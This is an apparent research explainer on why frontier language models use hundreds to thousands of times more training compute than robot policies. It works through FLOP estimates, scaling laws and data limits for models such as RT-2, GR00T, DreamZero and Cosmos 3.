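# The training compute gap between frontier language models and models for robotics and science

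## What training compute measures and why a gap could mean two things

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of the largest language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, use far more of it than developers of models for robots, proteins, materials or weather. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5e26 operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. That is about 860 times its estimate of 5.8e23 for GR00T-N1.5, a robot model that the chipmaker NVIDIA released a month earlier. The GR00T-N1.5 estimate includes the earlier training of the model's components on general images and text. The robotics training itself took only about 1e23 operations, one five-thousandth of the Grok 4 total.

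Biology lags too. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with at least 1e25 operations and identified 33. The search included biology, audio and game playing, but Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed models of that size in those fields.

A field's compute gap is the training compute of frontier language models (the largest general-purpose ones at the time of their release) divided by that of the field's own leading models. A gap in the hundreds or thousands could mean that nobody has yet paid to train bigger robotics and science models, and that whoever does so first will benefit. It could also mean that more training compute would improve these models little at present. Telling these apart requires some idea of how people count compute and how much it usually improves a model.

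### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Grok 4 was trained with almost three orders of magnitude more compute than GR00T-N1.5.

Two quantities fix most of the total for a language model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training tunes. Tokens are the pieces, often fragments of words, into which developers cut the training text; they can cut images, robot movements or protein sequences into tokens as well. The standard approximation is

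C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again, another 4.

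For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by six gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which is the figure in Epoch AI's list and about a thirteenth of the Grok 4 estimate.

In this rule, D is the number of tokens processed, so a second pass over the same text counts again. For networks that send each token through only some of their parameters, N is the number of parameters each token uses. The rule works poorly for networks that apply the same parameters at many points of a grid or a molecule, as many scientific models do. For these networks, and for models whose developers keep N and D secret, estimators can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice.

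### What a tenfold increase buys

Compute matters because of a regularity that researchers have found repeatedly in language models: error falls as a power law of compute. In symbols,

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where L is the model's error, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The error in question is usually the pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text, and adds that it can serve to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

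Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable error above the floor by 10^(−b). Because this proportion is constant, the absolute reduction shrinks with each step. The table starts from 100 units of removable error and shows results for two values of the exponent b, both chosen for illustration.

| Compute | Error left, b = 0.05 | Fall at this step | Error left, b = 0.3 | Fall at this step |
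|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 10× | 89.1 | 10.9 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 100× | 79.4 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| 1,000× | 70.8 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| 10,000× | 63.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

With the smaller exponent, the fourth tenfold increase removes 7.7 units of error, compared with 10.9 for the first, and takes a thousand times as much additional compute. With the larger exponent, the first two increases remove most of the removable error, so later ones can remove little. The exponent differs between fields and has to be measured. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) attempts this for robot models, covering data, model size and compute. The formula also assumes that data grow with the model. If the data stay fixed, error levels off sooner than the formula suggests.

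Diminishing returns like these don't prove that a field has reached its limit. Language models have them too, and the companies that build them have kept paying for each tenfold increase in compute because modest falls in loss have come with abilities that customers want. To show that robotics or biology has reached a limit, one would need evidence that the curve has gone flat rather than following a power law, or that nobody can use the improvement.

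### What a compute total includes

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving a science problem or writing code, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, but compute totals should include both stages. The rule C ≈ 6ND fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating attempts. This uses chips less efficiently, and outsiders seldom know how many attempts a laboratory made.

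Both stages together make up the final training run, which produces the released model, but most research compute goes to other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share of spending on research and development compute at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese, although OpenAI's budget was about 35 times MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, the final run's share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

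The compute gap compares the final training runs of each kind of model. Developers of robot and science models often start from a model that someone else has pretrained. The compute used to train those pretrained parameters is called inherited compute, and the compute the developers use to train on their field's own data is called domain-specific compute. Epoch AI adds the two together whenever the pretrained parameters affect what the robot does. For both robotics and language models, it leaves out the compute used to generate training data or run simulations, which could be a serious omission for a robot that learned largely in simulation.

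A FLOP total counts the operations used in training, but it is a poor measure of how efficiently they were used. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress runs at about 3x a year, with a plausible range of 2x to 6x, so developers need roughly a third as much compute each year for the same result. Partly for this reason, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories compare their models by pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposal with approval. Loss would not work for comparisons between fields, because a language model's error on text and a robot's error in placing its gripper have no common scale. FLOP totals can be compared between fields because an addition counts as one operation in both.

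### How large frontier runs are now

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models at the time, it grew by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. Developers achieved this with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year, but they may soon stop getting longer. It calculates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better hardware and algorithms. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

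At fivefold a year, the training compute of frontier language models took about three years to grow by a factor of 100 and a little over four to grow by a factor of 1,000. A 100,000-fold gap corresponds to about seven years of growth at that rate. A field whose compute grows more slowly falls further behind every year, even while its models get bigger.

The level of training compute is harder to pin down than the trend. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, but this estimate rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI concedes are often vague. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed a certain scale-up, and arrived at 246 million hours of NVIDIA H100 chip time. An H100 can perform nearly 1e15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so that many hours would yield 8.8e26 FLOP at full speed. A total of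 5e26 therefore implies that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak. That is high compared with the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on the H800, a version of the same chip with slower memory and connections. At 35%, the Grok 4 total would be nearer 3e26 FLOP, unless xAI did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's training compute estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also differ threefold, with 2.1e26 FLOP in one table and 6.4e25 in another. When developers reveal almost nothing, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. For models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

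Newer figures for 2026 fall both above and below the Grok 4 estimate. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times numbers that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 1e27 FLOP, twice that estimate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported a statement by Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief architect of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, often far less, including models that pushed the frontier of capability. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" still allows for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

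Larger runs are surely coming, if they have not happened already. SpaceX, which now develops Grok, said in a stock-market filing quoted in May by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, as estimated, the whole site could repeat that training in about a week.

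None of the newer figures is firm enough to replace 5e26, so the compute gaps from here on are relative to that figure. Using GPT-6 Astra as the standard instead would double them, and using a typical Claude model of 2026 would divide them by five or more. That tenfold spread would matter a good deal for a gap of 30. But these gaps run from the hundreds into the hundreds of thousands, so a different standard would change their size and they would still need explaining.

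### Headroom or limits

Under the headroom explanation, a field could make good use of far more compute now, but its funders and developers have not supplied it. Under the limits explanation, more compute would be of little use for now because data are scarce, returns are poor, or the finished model has to be small and fast. The answer can differ between fields, and both explanations can be partly true within one field. A weather or robotics group that trails by a factor of 1,000 might make good use of ten times its present compute but have no use for the remaining factor of 100. The useful question is how many of the missing orders of magnitude a field could use today.

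The two explanations differ first in what they imply about data. If there is headroom, developers should have more data than their models have absorbed. They stop training early, go through the data once or use only part of it, and a bigger model trained on the same collection does clearly better. If data are the limit, developers already go through their collections many times with little gain from extra passes, and they put new money into gathering more. This limit can be severe. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, using 5e26 FLOP in a single pass through 10 billion tokens would require a model with 8e15 parameters, some 20,000 times the size of Llama 3.1-405B. No sensible division of the budget between model size and data is this lopsided, and repeating the data helps only up to a point.

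The two explanations also imply different returns to more compute. If there is headroom, error must still be falling along its power law at the largest scale anyone has tried, and the drop must improve something users care about, such as how often a robot completes its task. Under the limits explanation, error either levels off or keeps falling without making the model more useful. For example, a robot that needs a new command several times a second can't use a network that is too large to produce one in time. An experiment that raised compute tenfold on the same data and measured the results in use would settle much of the argument in any one field.

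People most readily cite the behaviour of well-funded laboratories as evidence. If headroom were large, a company with plenty of chips should scale up a robot or protein model, gain a visible lead and prompt rivals to follow. Epoch AI notes that many of the strongest robot manipulation models come from the same laboratories that build much larger language models, and infers that the gap probably reflects limits on how effectively developers can use compute rather than a lack of access or willingness. (If those limits eased, developers could quickly use the idle capacity, or compute overhang.) The claim about access is hard to dispute. Google DeepMind trained RT-2, a 2023 robot model, with 5.7e23 FLOP, including inherited compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.58 million H100-equivalents for the compute DeepMind was using at the end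 of 2025. At the efficiency implied by the Grok 4 estimate, that fleet could complete a run the size of RT-2 in about eleven minutes. Adding ten times that compute for experiments would bring the total to about two hours.

A laboratory can hold back from larger training runs for reasons unrelated to their returns. A smaller version of this dispute arose over language models in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed this mainly to a shortage of chips and to reinforcement learning, which offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, although the decrease had seemed to confirm headlines from autumn 2024 that scaling was dead.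 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. If the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, OpenAI reached that scale in 2026, though the figure may include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

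OpenAI held back on training compute in 2025 even though the returns had not run out. A shortage of chips could explain that, but it can't explain the small amount of compute used for a robot model that needs only minutes of a company's fleet. The explanation may instead lie in data, returns and running costs, or the people who allocate the chips may have had more profitable uses for their own time and their engineers'.

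## How far robot policies trail frontier language models in training compute

The usual figure for the training compute gap between frontier language models and robot policies is about 100x, which Epoch AI calculated for August 2025. Robot policies are models that turn camera images, other sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. The figure includes only policies for manipulation, which means handling objects with a gripper or a hand. Based on the same estimates, Grok 4 used 860 times as much training compute as GR00T-N1.5. The 100x figure is smaller because Epoch AI compared two trend lines, and neither was close to the largest models in 2025.

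### How Epoch AI measured the gap

Epoch AI gathered candidate models from two public lists of robotics research, two robotics experts and its own database, then added notable works these sources had missed. It kept only works whose developers had tested the model on a manipulation task with a real robot. When a paper presented several versions of a model, Epoch AI chose the one that seemed most generally capable in those tests. This left 26 models, released between 2018 and June 2025, whose training compute it could estimate. The table lists eight of them, with the ratio of Grok 4's training compute (5e26 FLOP) to each model's.

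| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | August 2022 | 2.5e24 | 200 |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | July 2023 | 5.7e23 | 880 |
| Octo-Base | UC Berkeley and others | May 2024 | 5.8e20 | 860,000 |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others | June 2024 | 1.1e23 | 4,500 |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | October 2024 | 6.1e22 | 8,200 |
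| Helix | Figure AI | February 2025 | 8.8e22 | 5,700 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | June 2025 | 5.8e23 | 860 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, tuned for robots | NVIDIA and Meta AI | June 2025 | 1.4e24 | 360 |

Epoch AI identified the leading edge of the field by keeping each model that ranked among the five largest known at its release. Fourteen of the 26 models qualified. OpenVLA, π0 and Helix did not, although they are among the best-known robot policies of their time. Epoch AI built the frontier series by applying the same top-five filter to AI models of every kind released since 2018. Nearly all the recent models that passed are language models.

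Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, once for manipulation models and once for frontier language models. The fitted lines show compute growing about 4.5 times a year for manipulation models and 4.9 times a year for frontier models. On 1 August 2025, the fitted values were 2.3e24 FLOP for manipulation models and 2.2e26 FLOP for frontier models, a ratio of 96. Epoch AI gives the ratio as 100x for 6 August.

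Epoch AI used bootstrapping to estimate how far chance could have moved the lines. It resampled its list of models, repeating some and leaving out others, refitted the line to each sample, and kept the middle 90% of the results. The resulting range was 1.6e26 to 3.1e26 FLOP for the frontier line, a factor of about two, and 5.7e23 to 1.2e25 FLOP for the manipulation line, a factor of about 20. The manipulation range is wider because that line is fitted to only 14 widely scattered points. If the frontier value stays at 2.2e26 FLOP, the ends of the manipulation range correspond to gaps of 18 and almost 390 times. The data also can't show whether the gap has widened over the long run. The two lines were a factor of 44 apart at the start of 2018, but the 90% range for manipulation at that date spans a factor of 160.

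### Why the trend line flatters robotics

The manipulation line ends above every manipulation model of 2025. The closest is the robot-tuned Cosmos model, at 1.4e24 FLOP, which NVIDIA trained to predict video and researchers at Meta AI later fine-tuned on DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The largest 2025 model on the list that its own developer built as a robot policy is GR00T-N1.5, which is a factor of four below the line. Grok 4 is slightly more than a factor of two above the frontier line. As a result, Grok 4 used about 860 times as much training compute as GR00T-N1.5, although the two lines are only a factor of 100 apart.

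PaLM-SayCan, which Epoch AI calls a major outlier, accounts for much of the trend line's height. Google's language model PaLM chose each step of a task, and separate, far smaller policies moved the robot. The developers did not change PaLM's parameters, but Epoch AI still counts all 2.5e24 FLOP that Google had used to train it. Inner Monologue, a related Google system from the previous month, has the same total because it also used PaLM. Both totals are about 100 times the trend line's value at the systems' release dates.

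A simple least-squares fit to the 14 published estimates comes within 10% of Epoch AI's final value, so it can be used to check how much these two systems affect the result. Without them, the manipulation line ends at about 1e24 FLOP and the gap rises to about 230-fold. This still understates the gap, because removing two models from the top five allows smaller ones to qualify. When six models, including OpenVLA, π0 and Helix, are added under the same rule, the line ends at 3.3e23 FLOP and the gap is nearly 700-fold. Treating a frozen planner as part of the robot model therefore changes the estimated gap about sevenfold, which is more than the distance to either end of the bootstrapped range.

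The straight trend line also obscures a plateau in the largest robot policies. RT-2 used 5.7e23 FLOP of training compute in July 2023, its successor RT-2-X used 6.0e23 that October, and GR00T-N1.5 used 5.8e23 in June 2025. Over roughly the same period, the training compute of the largest language models rose from 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 5e26 for Grok 4. The gap between the largest purpose-built policies and the largest language models therefore grew from a factor of 37 to a factor of 860 in two years, almost entirely because language models used more compute. Computation was getting cheaper during this time, so a shortage of money alone would not easily explain the plateau. However, three models are thin evidence, and the list omits at least one important developer.

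### Inherited compute and robot training

The treatment of PaLM follows from Epoch AI's rule of counting a pretrained model's training compute whenever its parameters affect what the robot does. For example, Google DeepMind built RT-2 on PaLI-X-55B, a vision-language model (one trained on images and text). PaLI-X itself contains ViT-22B, an image model, and a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model UL2. RT-2's total of 5.7e23 FLOP includes the training compute of all these models. Epoch AI counts this compute because this kind of pretraining improves a robot's perception and planning.

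The rule makes sense for measuring how much computation lies behind a robot's behaviour, but it is much less useful for measuring how far anyone has scaled up robot training. In the summer of 2022, PaLM was close to the largest language model in existence, so PaLM-SayCan had a compute gap of about 1. Google had connected a robot to PaLM, but nobody had trained a robot at that scale. Any developer could close the gap the same way today without training anything.

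Domain-specific compute, which excludes compute inherited from earlier training, is far smaller than total compute. Epoch AI could separate it out for ten of its 26 models. The largest figure was 1e23 FLOP for GR00T-N1.5, which gives the 5,000-fold gap to Grok 4. NVIDIA had enlarged that model's training set with synthetic and simulated data. One of the other 16 models could have used more domain-specific compute, but the possibility is limited because only eight models on the list besides GR00T-N1.5 have totals above 1e23 FLOP, and those totals include inherited compute.

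Whether 860 or 5,000 better describes the gap depends on what robots lack. From inherited compute, a robot policy learns to recognise a mug and understand a request to fetch it, but it learns much less about how hard to grip. If robots mainly lack skill in movement, 5,000 better indicates how little of the relevant training anyone has tried. It may be equally true that developers stopped at 1e23 because they had nothing more to train on.

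### What the count leaves out

Neither number includes compute used to produce training data. NVIDIA's Cosmos video models generated some of the data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of N1.5, and Epoch AI puts the largest of them at 3e24 FLOP. Adding that to GR00T-N1's own 1.4e23 FLOP would multiply its total by 22 and cut its gap to Grok 4 from about 3,600 times to 160 times. This would overstate GR00T-N1's compute, since one video model can supply data for many robots. But the distinction between producing training data and controlling a robot is thin, since all of the video model's compute would count if the same model guided the robot while it worked.

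Models missing from the data could matter more. For most of the works it considered, Epoch AI could not clearly estimate training compute to within a factor of about 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude), and it had to leave many of them out. One of those left out was Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models. Under the counting rule, the training compute of such a policy includes all the compute used to train the underlying Gemini model. Among earlier Gemini models, Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6e25 FLOP to train and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0e25. A robot policy built on a model trained with that much compute would trail frontier language models by a factor of only 10 to 30. Google DeepMind may well have used a much smaller Gemini model, because a robot needs its commands quickly.

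Epoch AI also surveyed papers and industry news as of July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of training runs larger than those it lists. But the omission affects Google DeepMind, the developer best placed to put a frontier model inside a robot, so the low end of the inherited gap is uncertain. The domain-specific gap would change only if Google DeepMind had trained on robotics data at a much larger scale than NVIDIA.

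The bootstrapped ranges don't account for any of this. They reflect how much the 14 points scatter, and resampling those points can't account for models missing from the list.

### DreamZero

Epoch AI's measurement ends in the summer of 2025, and a new group of policies has since taken the lead. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that most frontier robot models had roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters in September 2026, largely because of the cost and speed of running them. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3.1-405B, would use 1.3e24 FLOP. It would need about 6 quadrillion tokens to reach 5e26 FLOP.

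NVIDIA's DreamZero is at the upper end of that range, and enough about it is public to estimate its training compute. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) call it a world action model because it predicts the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them. They started from Wan2.1, a pretrained video generator with 14 billion parameters, and trained it for 100,000 steps on about 500 hours of recordings from one type of robot. Each step used 128 examples, for a total of 12.8 million, and each example contains up to 33 video frames, compressed to 8.

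The number of tokens in each example depends on the image size. An independent developer's fine-tune of DreamZero, documented in *dreamzero yam molmoact2*, used three cameras at 320 by 176 pixels. Wan2.1 turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into one token, so a compressed frame at that size has 220 tokens per camera. Three cameras and 8 frames give about 5,300 tokens. Training roughly doubles this, because the model receives a clean copy of the earlier frames along with the noisy ones it has to restore. If NVIDIA used the same image size, the total is

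6 × (14 × 10^9 parameters) × (10,600 tokens) × (12.8 × 10^6 examples) ≈ 1.1e22 FLOP

The fine-tune's chip time provides another rough check. Processing 374,400 examples took about 625 chip-hours on NVIDIA B200s, or 6 chip-seconds each. At that pace, NVIDIA's 12.8 million examples would take about 21,000 chip-hours. If the chips sustained 520 trillion operations a second, a speed NVIDIA has reached in a well-tuned run on similar hardware, the total would be 4e22 FLOP. The fine-tune trained only small additions to the network, which takes about two-thirds of the computation of full training, so correcting for this raises the estimate to 6e22. A small developer's run was probably less efficient than NVIDIA's, which would lower the estimate. DreamZero's domain-specific compute was therefore between 1e22 and 6e22 FLOP, which is less than GR00T-N1.5's and 8,000 to 50,000 times less than Grok 4's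 total.

NVIDIA reached even this much training compute only by repeating its data. The 12.8 million full-length examples, at 6.6 seconds each, amount to about 23,000 hours of video, so the model went through its 500 hours of recordings nearly 50 times.

DreamZero's inherited compute is harder to estimate but surely larger. Each trillion tokens of Wan2.1's training would have taken 8.4e22 FLOP, more than all of the robot training. If Wan2.1 took as much compute as Cosmos-Predict1-7B, a video model half its size, DreamZero's total would be about 1.4e24 FLOP and the gap would be 360-fold. At least about 96% of that total would come from general video. In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues described DreamZero as the leader on RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies, so a leading policy of 2026 may have used less robot training than GR00T-N1.5 did a year earlier.

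### π0.7, Cosmos 3 and the newer GR00T models

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, makes the smaller of the two models that Chiam and colleagues single out. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a policy with about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a vision-language model released by Google, and 860 million belong to an added network that produces the movements. Each trillion tokens of Gemma's training would have taken 2.4e22 FLOP. Even if Google used as many tokens as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B, Gemma's training would have taken 3.7e23 FLOP, about 1,300 times less than Grok 4's. The compute used for the robot training can't be calculated from the parameter count alone, but a model of this size would have to process 3.3 trillion tokens of robotics data to match the 1e23 FLOP of GR00T-N1.5.

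π0.7 is also a good test of the counting rule. While the robot works, a separate model can draw a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and π0.7 uses the picture as a goal. Ai and colleagues built this second model from BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters. BAGEL's parameters affect the robot's movements, so its training compute counts. With the same generous assumption about tokens, that would add up to 1.3e24 FLOP and bring the gap down to about 300. But the developers trained π0.7 so that it can also run without the pictures. The same policy therefore has two totals, perhaps a factor of four or five apart, depending on whether the second model is switched on.

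Cosmos 3 was probably trained with more compute than any other open robot model, though its total is uncertain. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that handle language, images, video, sound and robot movements in one network. A robot-tuned version of the smaller model, Nano, ranked as the best policy on RoboArena at the time. NVIDIA measured Nano's training speed on 1,024 GB200 chips at about 520 trillion operations a second per chip, or 4.6e22 FLOP a day in total. One day at that rate would equal or exceed most estimates for DreamZero's entire robot training. A month would give 1.4e24 FLOP, the same as the older Cosmos model in Epoch AI's list. Three months would give about 4e24, roughly 120 times less than the 5e26 FLOP of a frontier language model. Reaching 5e26 on the same chips would take 30 years.

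Cosmos 3 also blurs the distinction that made PaLM-SayCan look like an outlier. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), a paper on software for training such models, reports that fine-tuning leaves the reasoning part of Cosmos 3 frozen and trains only the part that generates video and movements. PaLM was frozen too, but it sat outside the policy and only picked the next step. In Cosmos 3, the generating part draws on the reasoning part in every layer of the network. Leaving out frozen parameters would remove PaLM from the count, as critics of the 100x figure might want, but it would also remove the reasoning part of Cosmos 3, which shapes each movement of a robot that uses the model.

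NVIDIA's GR00T series is moving the same way. The Robot Report notes that GR00T N1.6 relies on Cosmos Reason, an NVIDIA vision-language model, to reason about and understand its surroundings. GamesBeat's *Nvidia expands open model families for agentic, physical and healthcare AI* reported that for GR00T N2, previewed in 2026, NVIDIA switched to a world action model based on the DreamZero research. Epoch AI's estimates stop at N1.5, and a comparable figure for N2 would depend mostly on the video model inside it. Video models take a lot of compute to train, so the inherited total will probably rise even if NVIDIA adds no robot training. For the newer Gemini Robotics models, as for the original, any total would be a guess without the training compute of the underlying Gemini models.

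### GEN-1.5 and training from scratch

The domain-specific record of 1e23 FLOP has probably been broken, most likely by GEN-1.5, a model that the robotics company Generalist AI trained from scratch on recordings of physical work. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes more than eight months of continuous pretraining without any simulated data. The company gives no parameter count, hours of data or compute total, so the model's training compute can't be estimated with the rule C ≈ 6ND.

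The length of the run still allows a rough estimate. An H100 chip running at 35% of its peak speed, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on the similar H800, performs about 7e21 operations in eight months. Fourteen of these chips would match GR00T-N1.5's 1e23 FLOP, and a company whose business is training large multimodal models almost certainly used more. With 100 chips, the total would be 7e23 FLOP and the gap about 700-fold. With 1,000 chips, the total would be 7e24 FLOP and the gap about 70-fold, which is smaller than Epoch AI's figure for 2025 even though that figure includes inherited compute.

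The chip count is a guess, and the gap changes in proportion to it. But a run of the larger size would make it hard to argue that robot training cannot make use of more than about 1e23 FLOP. Generalist AI reports that it continued the run because every measure it tracked was still improving.

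## How much compute the available robot data can use

GEN-1.5 was still improving after eight months of training, but Generalist AI was also adding new recordings to its training data during that time. A developer with a fixed collection of data can use extra compute only by training a larger model or by going through the data again. Researchers have measured how much each helps when the data is text. Their results and the hours of recordings that robotics companies have disclosed give a rough idea of how much compute robot data can use.

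### Compute-optimal training

Before 2022, developers of large language models put most of their growing budgets into size and trained nearly every model on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether this was the best use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with the formula

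L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, E the floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third is the error from too little data. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so one error falls as the other rises. Compute-optimal training uses the model size and number of tokens that minimize the sum of the two errors for that budget.

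The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, so model size and data should grow at the same rate. When the exponents are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α) for any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a B that is 2.85 times A and exponents of about 0.35, which produce the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

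The rule of thumb converts an amount of data into an amount of compute. Putting N = D/20 into C ≈ 6ND gives

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took 5.9e23 FLOP. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 5e26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would need about 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. A single pass over that text could use 2.7e28 FLOP. Potter adds that robotics has no comparable public stock of data.

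The compute that a dataset can use grows with the square of its size, so ten times the data can use a hundred times the compute. A 1,000-fold compute gap therefore corresponds to a data gap of about 32-fold.

The 20-to-1 ratio is a guide to using training compute efficiently, but developers do not always follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many deliberately train a smaller model on more tokens because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was trained on 39 tokens per parameter. This approach uses less compute than 0.3D² on the same data. Training a larger model than the ratio suggests uses more compute and can still lower the loss, but it does not change the data term B/D^β. In this formula, the loss of a model trained in one pass over the data cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

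### What repeated passes buy

The other way to spend compute on fixed data is to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and an identical model made one pass through 178 billion. The loss of the first was only 0.5% higher. They summarised their results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

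D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique data. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Training on the same data four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much data. The four passes use four times the compute, and a developer can also make the model four times as large to match, as in the comparison above, so the useful compute grows 16-fold.

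With many more passes, a model starts to memorise its training data and does worse on new data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that this damage grows faster than the number of passes and is worse for larger models. Extra compute can even make a model worse. With 500 million unique tokens and 1e19 FLOP, they chose the model size as if repeated tokens were as good as new ones, and so trained 390 million parameters for eight passes. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, was 18.95. When they doubled the compute and chose the model size in the same way, perplexity rose to 20.44. Using the doubled compute to train a model of 2.2 billion parameters for only three passes lowered it to 17.73.

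Better training methods allow a fixed amount of data to make use of much more compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Performance kept improving with model size once they increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual level. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) helped further. Their best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would have achieved with 3.75 times the data. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimated a gain equivalent to 5.17 times the data.

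Training the ensemble that achieved this gain took about 1.3e20 FLOP, if each of its five models made 16 passes through the data, in line with the settings Kim and colleagues describe. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass through 200 million tokens, and enough for such a pass through 100 times as much fresh text.

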